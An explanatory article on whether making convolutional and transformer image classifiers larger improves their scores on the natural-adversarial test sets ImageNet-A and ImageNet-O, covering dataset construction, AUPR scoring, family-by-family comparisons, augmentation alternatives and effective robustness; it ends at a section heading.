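# Does making networks wider and deeper improve robustness to natural adversarial examples?

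## The two test sets and how they are scored

Natural adversarial examples are ordinary, unedited photographs that researchers have collected because an image classifier gets them wrong. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The standard list comes from ImageNet-1K, a dataset of 1,000 classes with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which are kept out of training. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and two test sets. ImageNet-A holds 7,500 photographs of things that belong to ImageNet-1K classes, and a good classifier should name them correctly. One of them shows a candle and no pumpkin, but a classifier labelled it a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence. ImageNet-O holds 2,000 photographs of things outside all 1,000 classes, and a good classifier should show little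 confidence in any label it gives them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reported that larger networks, trained on the same data, do better on both sets, with slower progress on ImageNet-O. Developers already build larger networks because they are more accurate on ordinary images. If size alone also brought robustness, meaning accuracy that holds up on unusual inputs, nobody would need to work on robustness separately. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability, lists ImageNet-A among the static adversarial benchmarks whose scores correlate highly with general capability. That is consistent with robustness improving through normal progress. But more capable models usually differ from weaker ones in training data and training methods as well as size, so we cannot tell from the correlation which of these explains the higher scores.

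A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that a network misclassifies, found by searching a very large collection of real photographs. Most research on adversarial examples instead studies altered images. The attacker takes a picture $x$ that the network classifies correctly and adds a small disturbance $\delta$, computed to push the network towards a wrong answer while keeping the size of the disturbance, $\|\delta\|_p$, under a fixed limit. The picture usually looks unchanged to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues, following earlier critics of the field, argue that natural examples are closer to what a real attacker would use, since an attacker can often submit any picture and can imitate known errors. The errors also carry over from one network to another. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used to select the images, classifies only about 2% of ImageNet-A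 correctly.

### ImageNet-A: familiar classes, difficult photographs

Both sets were built by adversarial filtration, which means running a chosen model on many candidate images and discarding those it handles correctly. Researchers in natural language processing had already built text datasets this way.

Hendrycks and colleagues first cut the 1,000 classes down to 200, so that any mistake among those left would be serious. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is a much worse error than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes, classes whose appearance had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), very broad classes ("spiral"), and classes that often form the background of other pictures ("valley"). They also avoided groups of classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee", "bee house" and "honeycomb".

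For each remaining class, they downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of animals, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. They needed far more pictures than ImageNet could supply. If they had started from the original ImageNet test images, the first round of filtering would have left some classes empty.

Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, did that filtering. Both were trained on ImageNet-1K. One was then trained further on just the 200 classes, while the other was used as it was, ignoring its outputs for the other 800. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph (by convention the four corners and the centre, plus the mirror image of each). A photograph was removed if either network classified any crop correctly.

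A second rule removed near misses, where a network gives the wrong answer but ranks the correct class a close second. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted every image for which either ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A third rule kept the errors varied by allowing each frequent confusion, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, at most 15 times on the shortlist. The team then went through the shortlist by hand, looking for good-quality images that showed the correct class and no other. Graduate students spent several months labelling the two sets.

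The dragonfly class shows how severe the selection was. The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly images from iNaturalist. A basic filter left 8,925, and the shortlist contained 1,452, from which they picked 80, or roughly one in every thousand downloads. They say hundreds more on the shortlist would also have worked, so the final cut was due more to how few images they needed than to a shortage of hard ones.

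The score on ImageNet-A is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of photographs for which the network's highest-rated class is the correct one. Guessing at random among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. Ordinary classifiers usually exceed 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, so the classes are not hard in general. People also checked that each photograph shows its class, so a low score points to a weakness in the network more than to unreadable pictures, and a better network could score much higher. The bottom of the scale is more arbitrary, because it depends on ResNet-50 having been used to filter the photographs.

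### ImageNet-O: photographs from outside the list

Unlike ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O contains images from outside the ImageNet-1K classes. Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that includes those 1,000 classes, and removed every image that belonged to them. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and kept those it confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. They then checked these manually for quality and kept 2,000. One of the unfamiliar classes is "verdigris", the green coating that forms on old copper. The team also picked 200 ImageNet-1K classes to serve as the familiar classes in the test, and these are not the same 200 used for ImageNet-A.

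Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-22K to avoid a weakness in earlier tests of out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling inputs from unfamiliar classes apart from familiar ones. Those tests often compared ImageNet pictures with random noise, computer-generated blobs, close-ups of textures or photographs of scenes. A detector can identify some of these from local image statistics alone, without recognising what the picture shows. The images in ImageNet-22K were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, so colour, framing and resolution are less useful for telling them apart. Training on ImageNet-22K would include the supposedly unfamiliar classes and make the test trivial, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise training only on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

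The two sets test different kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Let $X$ be the image and $Y$ its class. ImageNet-A changes the distribution of $X$ given $Y$. "Dragonfly" is still on the list of classes and still the right answer, but the dragonflies look unlike those in the training set. ImageNet-O changes the set of possible values of $Y$, so the list contains no right answer. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) makes the same distinction and reserves the term class-out-of-distribution for the second case. A network could improve on one set without improving on the other, because naming an oddly posed dragonfly requires recognising more of the variety within a class, while avoiding a confident label for verdigris requires detecting that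 no class fits.

### Scoring confidence

An ImageNet classifier has no output for "none of these". For each class $k$ it computes a number $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, serves as the network's confidence in its answer. The anomaly score is the negative of this confidence, so a photograph classified with 35% confidence (score −0.35) counts as more anomalous than one classified with 97% confidence (score −0.97).

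Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They acknowledged that, because of the exponentials, small differences in $z_k$ can become large differences in probability. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The confidence therefore means little if taken literally, but it still tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and a detector needs only that ordering. *In or Out?* (2023) tested many newer detectors on a set of individually checked unfamiliar images and found that many of them did not consistently improve on this score.

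The detector flags every image whose anomaly score is above a chosen threshold. Unfamiliar images count as positives. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. Recall is the share of all unfamiliar images that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number it misses. A high threshold usually gives high precision and low recall, and lowering it raises recall but produces more false positives. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises performance over all thresholds.

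A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a network looks at six photographs, two of them unfamiliar, and they are ranked from least to most confident:

| Rank | Confidence | Photograph | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | unfamiliar | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 48% | familiar | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 62% | familiar | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 80% | unfamiliar | 2/4 | 2/2 |
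| 5 | 91% | familiar | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| 6 | 97% | familiar | 2/6 | 2/2 |

Recall rises only at ranks 1 and 4, by one half each time. Adding up the area in steps, a common method, gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, an AUPR of 75%.

Many studies instead report AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of familiar images flagged by mistake. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The table contains 2 × 4 = 8 such pairs. The unfamiliar photograph at rank 1 ranks above all four familiar ones and the one at rank 4 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 75%, the same as the AUPR. If the unfamiliar photographs were at ranks 2 and 3 instead, each would rank above three familiar ones and the AUROC would still be 75%. The AUPR would drop to ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔, about 58%, because a familiar photograph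 would be at rank 1 and AUPR penalizes mistakes at the top of the ranking more heavily.

AUROC and AUPR also have different chance levels. Random scoring always gives an AUROC of 50%. For AUPR, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that chance equals the share of positives in the test, P / (P + N), because every stretch of a long random list contains unfamiliar images in about that proportion. The familiar side of ImageNet-O has 10,000 validation images, 50 for each of its 200 classes. With 2,000 unfamiliar images added, chance is 2,000 / 12,000, or about 16.7%. A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images would have a chance level of 50%, so AUPR figures are not directly comparable between tests with different proportions of unfamiliar images.

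A network can also score below chance, and ImageNet-O makes this likely because it favours images that networks classify with high confidence. A network that gave every unfamiliar image more confidence than every familiar one would have an AUPR of about 9%. Scores can therefore range from roughly 9% to 100%, with chance at 16.7%. One percentage point on ImageNet-A always means 75 photographs, but a point of AUPR doesn't correspond to a fixed number of images. "Slower improvement" on ImageNet-O is therefore a loose comparison, and the best measure of progress is how far a network has moved from chance towards 100%.

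The familiar images also add some noise to the scores. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses a relabelling of all 50,000 validation images that assigned 2,597 of them, about 5%, to none of the 1,000 classes. If any of these are among the 10,000 familiar images, a network loses points for being rightly unsure about them.

### Reading the names of networks

The networks in the original comparisons are mostly convolutional. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and produces a stack of maps, called channels, each showing where some pattern occurs. Width is the number of channels in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

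Making networks deeper used to be difficult. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. The paper introduced the residual block, a few layers with a shortcut that adds their input $x$ to their output $F(x)$. The block outputs $F(x) + x$, so its layers need to learn only the correction $F(x)$. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%. Networks built this way are called ResNets, and the number in the name is the depth. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks of three layers each, plus one layer at the start and one at the end. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks with the same channel counts at each stage, so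 the two networks differ in depth but not in width.

Making a network wider is another way to add parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) multiplied the number of channels in each block by a widening factor and found consistent gains at several depths on small-image datasets. One of its wide 40-layer networks trained eight times faster than a thin network with a comparable number of parameters.

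*Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, 2016) derived ResNeXt from ResNet. ResNeXt's blocks use grouped convolutions, which split the channels into groups and process each group separately. In ResNeXt-101 (32×8d), 101 is the depth, 32 is the number of groups and 8 is the number of channels per group in the first stage. That makes 256 channels in the first stage, and the number doubles at each later stage. ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) has the same depth and number of groups but half as many channels per group, so comparing the two isolates the effect of width. By the paper's parameter formula, a first-stage block has about 70,000 parameters in the narrower network and about 150,000 in the wider one. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) are almost the same size, at 25.5 and 25.0 million parameters, so any difference between their scores has to come from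 something other than scale.

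## Comparisons within network families trained on the same data

The claim that larger networks handle natural adversarial examples better started with measurements by Hendrycks and colleagues. In the version of their paper presented at the CVPR conference in 2021, they scored 27 networks and variants, all trained only on ImageNet-1K, on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. They concluded that "simply increasing the width and number of layers" of a network is enough to raise its score on both sets. In the caption of the full table, they added that ImageNet-O performance "is improving more slowly."

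The most useful comparisons are within a family of networks that share a design and differ mainly in size. Three of the families have not been described yet. VGG networks are an older design that stacks convolutional layers without shortcuts. Dual path networks (DPN) combine the ResNet shortcut with a second path that carries the outputs of earlier layers forward. Res2Net splits the channels inside each block into groups and feeds the output of one group into the next, so a single block can detect patterns at several scales. The numbers in brackets are changes from the next smaller network in the family.

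| Network | What grows | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | | 2.63 | 16.58 |
| VGG-19 | depth | 2.11 (−0.52) | 16.80 (+0.22) |
| ResNet-18 | | 1.15 | 15.23 |
| ResNet-34 | depth | 1.87 (+0.72) | 16.00 (+0.77) |
| ResNet-50 | depth, with a new block type | 2.17 (+0.30) | 16.20 (+0.20) |
| ResNet-101 | depth | 4.72 (+2.55) | 17.20 (+1.00) |
| ResNet-152 | depth | 6.05 (+1.33) | 18.00 (+0.80) |
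| ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) | | 4.81 | 17.60 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | depth | 5.85 (+1.04) | 19.60 (+2.00) |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | width | 10.2 (+4.35) | 20.51 (+0.91) |
| DPN-68 | | 3.53 | 17.78 |
| DPN-98 | depth and width | 9.15 (+5.62) | 21.10 (+3.32) |
| Res2Net-50 | | 14.59 | 19.50 |
| Res2Net-101 | depth | 21.84 (+7.25) | 22.69 (+3.19) |
| Res2Net-152 | depth | 22.4 (+0.56) | 23.90 (+1.21) |

AUPR rises in all ten of the table's steps up in network size, and accuracy rises in nine. The exception is VGG-19, which classifies 39 fewer photographs correctly than VGG-16. Both VGG networks score so low that the drop is weak evidence about depth in general, although it is consistent with the older finding that networks without shortcut connections gain less from extra layers.

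### Depth and width separately

Most of the steps change only depth. ResNet-101 has 17 more blocks than ResNet-50, and ResNet-152 has 17 more than ResNet-101. The first 17 blocks add 2.55 points of accuracy and 1.00 of AUPR, and the second 17 add 1.33 and 0.80. The gains fall more sharply in the Res2Net family, where the first extension adds 7.25 points of accuracy and 3.19 of AUPR, and the second adds only 0.56 and 1.21. In both families, added layers bring smaller gains as the network gets deeper, and the gains shrink faster for accuracy than for AUPR.

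The step from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 is harder to interpret because it changes both depth and block design. Both networks have 16 blocks, but those of ResNet-50 have three layers instead of two and output more channels. This step also produces the smallest combined gain among the ResNets.

There is much less evidence on width than on depth, because only one pair of convolutional networks in the table isolates width: ResNeXt-101 at 32×4d and at 32×8d. Doubling the channels in each group raised accuracy by 4.35 points and AUPR by 0.91. Going from ResNeXt-50 to the deeper ResNeXt-101 at 32×4d raised accuracy by 1.04 points and AUPR by 2.00. However, the deeper ResNets and the deeper Res2Net-101 gained more accuracy than AUPR, so depth does not in general help a network notice unfamiliar objects more than it helps it name odd-looking ones. A single pair of networks is also weak evidence that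 width mainly helps with naming.

DeiT, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, provides a second test of width. It cuts a picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Its three sizes all have 12 layers, and each is twice as wide as the one before. Hendrycks and colleagues measured accuracies of 7.25%, 19.1% and 28.2% on ImageNet-A, and AUPRs of 17.4%, 20.9% and 24.8% on ImageNet-O. Width clearly helps on both sets, and the gains are larger than in any of the convolutional families.

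Counting parameters puts depth and width on a common scale. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a thesis by one of the co-authors, gives 25.5 million parameters for ResNet-50 and 60 million for ResNet-152. That is about 1.2 doublings, each adding roughly 3.1 points of accuracy and 1.5 of AUPR. ResNeXt-50 has 25.0 million parameters and the wider ResNeXt-101 has 88 million. That is about 1.8 doublings, each adding 3.0 points of accuracy and 1.6 of AUPR. The rates are close, although the ResNets grew only in depth and the ResNeXts grew in both depth and width. Each rate comes from just two networks, so it can't safely be extended to much larger ones. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), a later analysis of 962 models, also identifies parameter count as the apparent main driver of accuracy on ImageNet-A.

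### How much slower ImageNet-O improves

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises by 3.88 points and AUPR on ImageNet-O rises by 1.80 points, a little under half as much. Relative gains (accuracy almost triples, while AUPR grows by a ninth) greatly exaggerate the difference, because chance performance is far higher for AUPR than for accuracy.

A fairer measure is the share of the smaller network's gap to 100% that the larger network closes. ResNet-50 is 97.83 points short of 100% on ImageNet-A, and ResNet-152 closes 3.88 of those points, or about 4.0%. On ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 is 83.80 points short, and ResNet-152 closes 1.80, or about 2.1%. The next table adds the same calculation for three more families, comparing the smallest network listed above with the largest in each.

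| Family | Share of remaining accuracy gained | Share of remaining AUPR gained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) to ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| DPN-68 to DPN-98 | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Res2Net-50 to Res2Net-152 | 9.1% | 5.5% |

By this measure, ImageNet-O scores improve 54% to 69% as fast as ImageNet-A scores. The caption's claim holds for whole families, but the gap between the two rates is moderate, and neither score rises quickly.

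It also fails at some individual steps. AUPR rises by more points than accuracy from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 at 32×4d, from Res2Net-101 to Res2Net-152, from VGG-16 to VGG-19 and, by a small margin, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34. Comparing only the two 32×4d ResNeXts would suggest that size helps more with unfamiliar classes than with difficult photographs.

Even the larger networks are much closer to chance than to perfect performance. ResNet-50's AUPR of 16.20% is below the 16.67% expected from random scoring, so about a quarter of ResNet-152's gain over it only brings the score up to chance. ResNet-152 is 1.6% of the way from chance to perfect detection, and 5.6% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on ImageNet-A. Res2Net-152, the best of the convolutional networks, is 8.7% of the way on detection and 22% on ImageNet-A.

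Both sets contain images selected with a ResNet-50, which keeps that design's scores near the minimum and makes it a poor baseline for measuring gains from size. The ResNeXt, DPN and Res2Net families start from networks that were not used in the selection, and they also improve with size. AUPR compresses differences between detectors that perform near chance, so the measure may account for some of the slow improvement.

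### Sampling error and training runs

A test set is a sample, and another 7,500 photographs chosen in the same way would give slightly different scores. For a network with accuracy $p$ on $n$ photographs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.17 points for ResNet-50 and 0.28 for ResNet-152. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two networks has a standard error of about 0.32 points, and the measured difference of 3.88 is twelve times as large. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both networks were tested on the same photographs and tend to misclassify the same ones. Sampling error could easily explain the 0.30 points between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 or the 0.56 between Res2Net-101 and Res2Net-152, but not the overall gain. The standard error of AUPR has no formula this simple, but with only 2,000 unfamiliar images,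 a difference of 0.20 could well be noise.

Variation between training runs is harder to judge. Training starts from random numbers, which affect the finished network. Hendrycks and colleagues report one score per network and no repeat runs, so their table doesn't show how much a second ResNet-152 would differ from the first.

Other experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies with the random seed. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard took a pretrained ResNet-50 and varied the seed 50 times. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, with 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds, according to the summary in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). Picard found that pretraining reduces this variation, so networks trained from scratch may vary more. According to the same 2026 paper, Jordan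 (2023) found that seeds which did better on one set of test data did no better, on average, on a second set. A seed that does better on ordinary ImageNet therefore need not do better on ImageNet-A.

The spread between training runs can be wider on shifted data. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) trained each ResNet with three seeds and measured standard deviations of 1.32 points for ResNet-50, 0.94 for ResNet-101 and 0.52 for ResNet-152 on images unlike the training data. Those networks scored between 82% and 90%. A network that gets only 2% of ImageNet-A right has less room to vary, so a standard deviation of one point there is a pessimistic assumption. Under that assumption, the difference between two networks would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The gain from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 is nearly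 three times that and would still stand out, but most steps between neighbouring sizes would not.

The consistency across families is stronger evidence than any one step up in size, and random seeds are a poor explanation for it. If size made no difference to AUPR, every ordering of the scores within a family would be equally likely. The chance that all five families would be in perfect order of size would then be 1 in 5! × 3! × 2! × 3! × 2!, or 1 in 17,280.

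Training recipes are a more serious worry than seeds. The networks share their training images, so a larger network's lead cannot come from training on more of them. But for most networks Hendrycks and colleagues don't say who trained the weights or how, and settings such as the length of training matter. In an early version of the paper, they trained a ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) from scratch on only the 200 ImageNet-A classes, and it scored 1.31%. The same design scores 4.81% in the 2021 table. That 3.5-point gap is nearly as large as the one between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, even though the two ResNeXt-50s have the same depth and width.

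*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) also reports 10.2% for the ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-101 (32×8d), the same figure as in the table. Both groups probably downloaded the same public weights, so the match confirms the scoring but not what a new training run would produce.

### Size beside other changes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested several other ways of improving ResNet-50. Some change the training images (data augmentation), and others change the design of the blocks. The next table ranks them by accuracy on ImageNet-A, with ResNet-152 for comparison.

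| Network | Change from plain ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 + adversarial training | training pictures with computed disturbances | 1.68 | |
| ResNet-50 | none | 2.17 | 16.20 |
| ResNet-50 + style transfer | training pictures repainted with textures from art | 2.30 | |
| ResNet-50 + AugMix | blends of several distortions | 3.8 | |
| ResNet-50 + Cutout | random regions blanked out | 4.4 | |
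| ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) | grouped convolutions | 4.81 | 17.60 |
| ResNet-50 + MoEx | statistics of internal features swapped between pictures | 5.5 | |
| ResNet-152 | 34 more blocks | 6.05 | 18.00 |
| ResNet-50 + Squeeze-and-Excitation | channels reweighted for each picture | 6.17 | 17.52 |
| ResNet-50 + Mixup | pairs of pictures and their labels averaged | 6.6 | |
| ResNet-50 + CutMix | regions of one picture pasted into another | 7.3 | |
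| Res2Net-50 | Res2Net blocks | 14.59 | 19.50 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call the augmentation results lacklustre because even CutMix adds only about 5 points. But tripling the depth adds less, and CutMix and Mixup, which add no parameters, each lift a ResNet-50 above a plain ResNet-152. Basart concludes that larger models help on ImageNet-A and that diverse data augmentation usually does not help much, but the comparison supporting this conclusion omits CutMix and Mixup. It includes weaker augmentations, such as AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment, which passes training images through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights, reaches 3.5%. Basart lists 2.0% for style transfer, slightly below the plain network.

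Larger networks do have an advantage on ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the augmentation results for that set because the techniques hardly helped, whereas ResNet-152 gains 1.80 points. So a better training recipe can match a much deeper network at recognising difficult photographs of familiar things, but the same recipes don't seem to make a network less confident about unfamiliar classes.

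Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist the computed perturbations used in standard attacks, is a poor substitute for a larger network. The early version of the paper reported slight gains on ImageNet-A for a ResNeXt-50, but the strongest form of the training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes from 89.22% to 81.88%. In the later experiment with ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A itself.

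Grouped convolutions, used in ResNeXt-50, improve accuracy as much as moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, without making the network bigger than ResNet-50. Squeeze-and-Excitation improves accuracy more, with few extra parameters. It averages each channel over the image, uses those averages to compute a weight for each channel, and multiplies the channel by its weight. A ResNet-50 with this addition does slightly better on ImageNet-A than a plain ResNet-152. The addition gains 4.00 points at 50 layers, 3.83 at 101 and 3.30 at 152, so its benefit is largely additional to the gain from depth. On ImageNet-O, the benefit falls from 1.32 points at 50 layers to 0.65 at 152.

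Res2Net blocks make the largest difference. Res2Net-50 has about 25.7 million parameters, almost the same as ResNet-50, and scores 12.42 points higher on ImageNet-A. ResNets and ResNeXts gain about 3 points each time their parameters double, so at that rate a plain network would need roughly 16 times as many parameters to gain as much. Some of the gain may come from changes other than the blocks, because the scores are for a revised release, v1b, which beat the original Res2Net by more than two points on ordinary ImageNet. On ImageNet-O, the gain is 3.30 points, which is also more than ResNets gain by going from 50 to 152 layers.

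Judging by Basart's figures, better accuracy on ordinary ImageNet seems to explain only part of the gains these changes bring on ImageNet-A. The error rate on ordinary ImageNet is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 21.7% for ResNet-152. Squeeze-and-Excitation lowers ResNet-50's error to 22.4% and AugMix lowers it to 22.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-A is 6.2% with Squeeze-and-Excitation and 3.8% with AugMix. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times as large as ordinary ImageNet, also gives an ordinary error of 22.4% but raises ImageNet-A accuracy to 11.4%.

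The transformers differ from the convolutional networks in both architecture and training. DeiT-small has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50 and beats it by 4.5 points on ImageNet-A. But its developers trained it with heavy augmentation, including Mixup, and Mixup alone improved a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility that augmentation explains DeiT-small's advantage, and their comparison can't rule it out.

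Later work found that input resolution also affects robustness, independently of the number of parameters. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) tested four redesigned ResNets, each with roughly the computing cost of a ResNet-50. With input images 224 pixels across, the usual size, they scored between 11.8% and 14.0% on ImageNet-A, less than DeiT. At 320 pixels, they scored between 19.0% and 22.3%. The suggested reason is that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small in the frame. The higher resolution raised their scores by 6.5 to 10.5 percentage points, more than the gain in any of the ResNet or ResNeXt size comparisons.

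Increasing a network's size is therefore one of several ways to raise accuracy on ImageNet-A, and among the less effective for the number of parameters it adds. It can be combined with the others. Basart added both AugMix and DeepAugment to the large ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) and raised its accuracy from 10.2% to 11.5%. This 1.3-point gain is close to the 1.7 points that the same pair added to ResNet-50.

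### Calibration and error detection

A network that gets most of ImageNet-A wrong could still be useful if it were unsure when it was wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first is calibration error. A well-calibrated classifier is correct on 60% of the pictures to which it gives 60% confidence. If $C$ is the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $Y$ the true class, the error is

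$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

This is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, with large gaps counting extra.

The second measure, the area under the response rate accuracy curve (AURRA), tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The curve shows a network's accuracy when it answers only the pictures it is most confident about, as the share it answers grows from almost none to all. For example, if a network ranks four pictures from most to least confident and gets only the first and third right, its accuracy is 1/1, then 1/2, 2/3 and 2/4. These average 67%, although the network is right on only half the pictures. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, AURRA would on average equal plain accuracy.

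In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chart calibration error and AURRA on ImageNet-A for a baseline and a larger network in each of the ResNet, ResNeXt and DPN families. The early version of the paper lists the pairs as ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, ResNeXt-101 at 32×4d and at 64×4d, and DPN-68 and DPN-98. The larger network had lower calibration error and higher AURRA in all three families. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation also improved both measures.

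Some of this improvement follows directly from higher accuracy. Calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. A network with 6% accuracy and 50% average confidence has an error of at least 44%, and if its accuracy rises by a point while its confidence stays the same, that minimum falls by a point. Higher accuracy also directly raises AURRA. Hendrycks and colleagues published these results only as bar charts, without values, so it is hard to tell how much the larger networks improved beyond what higher accuracy alone would produce.

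Calibration and AURRA remained poor even for the larger networks. The calibration errors are shown on a scale from 30% to 65%, and AURRA on one that stops at 20%. The larger networks' confidence on ImageNet-A far exceeded their accuracy, and excluding their least confident predictions would still have left most of the rest wrong.

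## A survey of hundreds of trained models

Larger networks are usually more accurate on ordinary photographs too, so their gains on ImageNet-A might be no more than any better classifier would achieve. Checking this requires testing many networks of varying accuracy on more than one kind of unusual photograph. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, a collection about 100 times larger than earlier ones.

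They used mostly networks that other groups had already trained. They describe 78 as standard, meaning trained on ImageNet-1K with no special attention to robustness. These range from AlexNet (2012) to EfficientNet (2019). Another 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a change to the architecture. A further 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet-1K. These counts add up to 194, but the appendix lists 88 standard networks, including eight trained on only part of ImageNet-1K, which brings the total to 204.

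Most of the 213 conditions alter the ordinary test images with noise, blur, simulated weather, compression or computed disturbances. Seven natural shifts use unaltered images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet-1K. Two sets contain single video frames, two more tests score a network on its worst result among near-identical neighbouring frames, and the seventh is ImageNet-A. The survey doesn't include ImageNet-O, so it covers only the classification of objects from classes the networks were trained on.

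People have reviewed the labels of all seven datasets, and they classify ImageNetV2 about as accurately as the original test images. An ideal network should therefore be almost as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original images.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues start with an example in which network A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on a shifted one, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B loses 14 points and A loses only 5. Ranking them by shifted accuracy alone would put B first and hide this difference, because B's higher ordinary accuracy also raises its shifted score.

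Their solution is to compare each network with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. If $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the ordinary accuracy of network $f$ and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its shifted accuracy, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard network whose ordinary accuracy is $x$. A network with no special robustness has $\rho = 0$.

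To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues plot the standard networks and fit a straight line. They first convert each accuracy into log-odds, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, because accuracy cannot go above 100% and a straight line through the raw percentages eventually would. On the new scale, equal steps multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal amounts. Going from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does going from 90% to 94.7%. The fitted line is

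$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$$

Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, so that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. Network A has odds of 4 to 1 on ordinary images. The line predicts odds of 2 to 1 on shifted images, or 66.7% accuracy, and A scores 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. Network B has odds of 9 to 1 on ordinary images. The line predicts 4.5 to 1 on shifted images, or 81.8%, and B scores 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points, even though it gets more shifted images right than A.

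High effective robustness isn't always useful, since a change to a network can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a modification produces. On one of the worst-frame video tests, for example, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, the adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than standard networks with equally low standard accuracy, but those ResNet-50s got fewer of the worst frames right than a plain ResNet-50.

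### The bend in the ImageNet-A results

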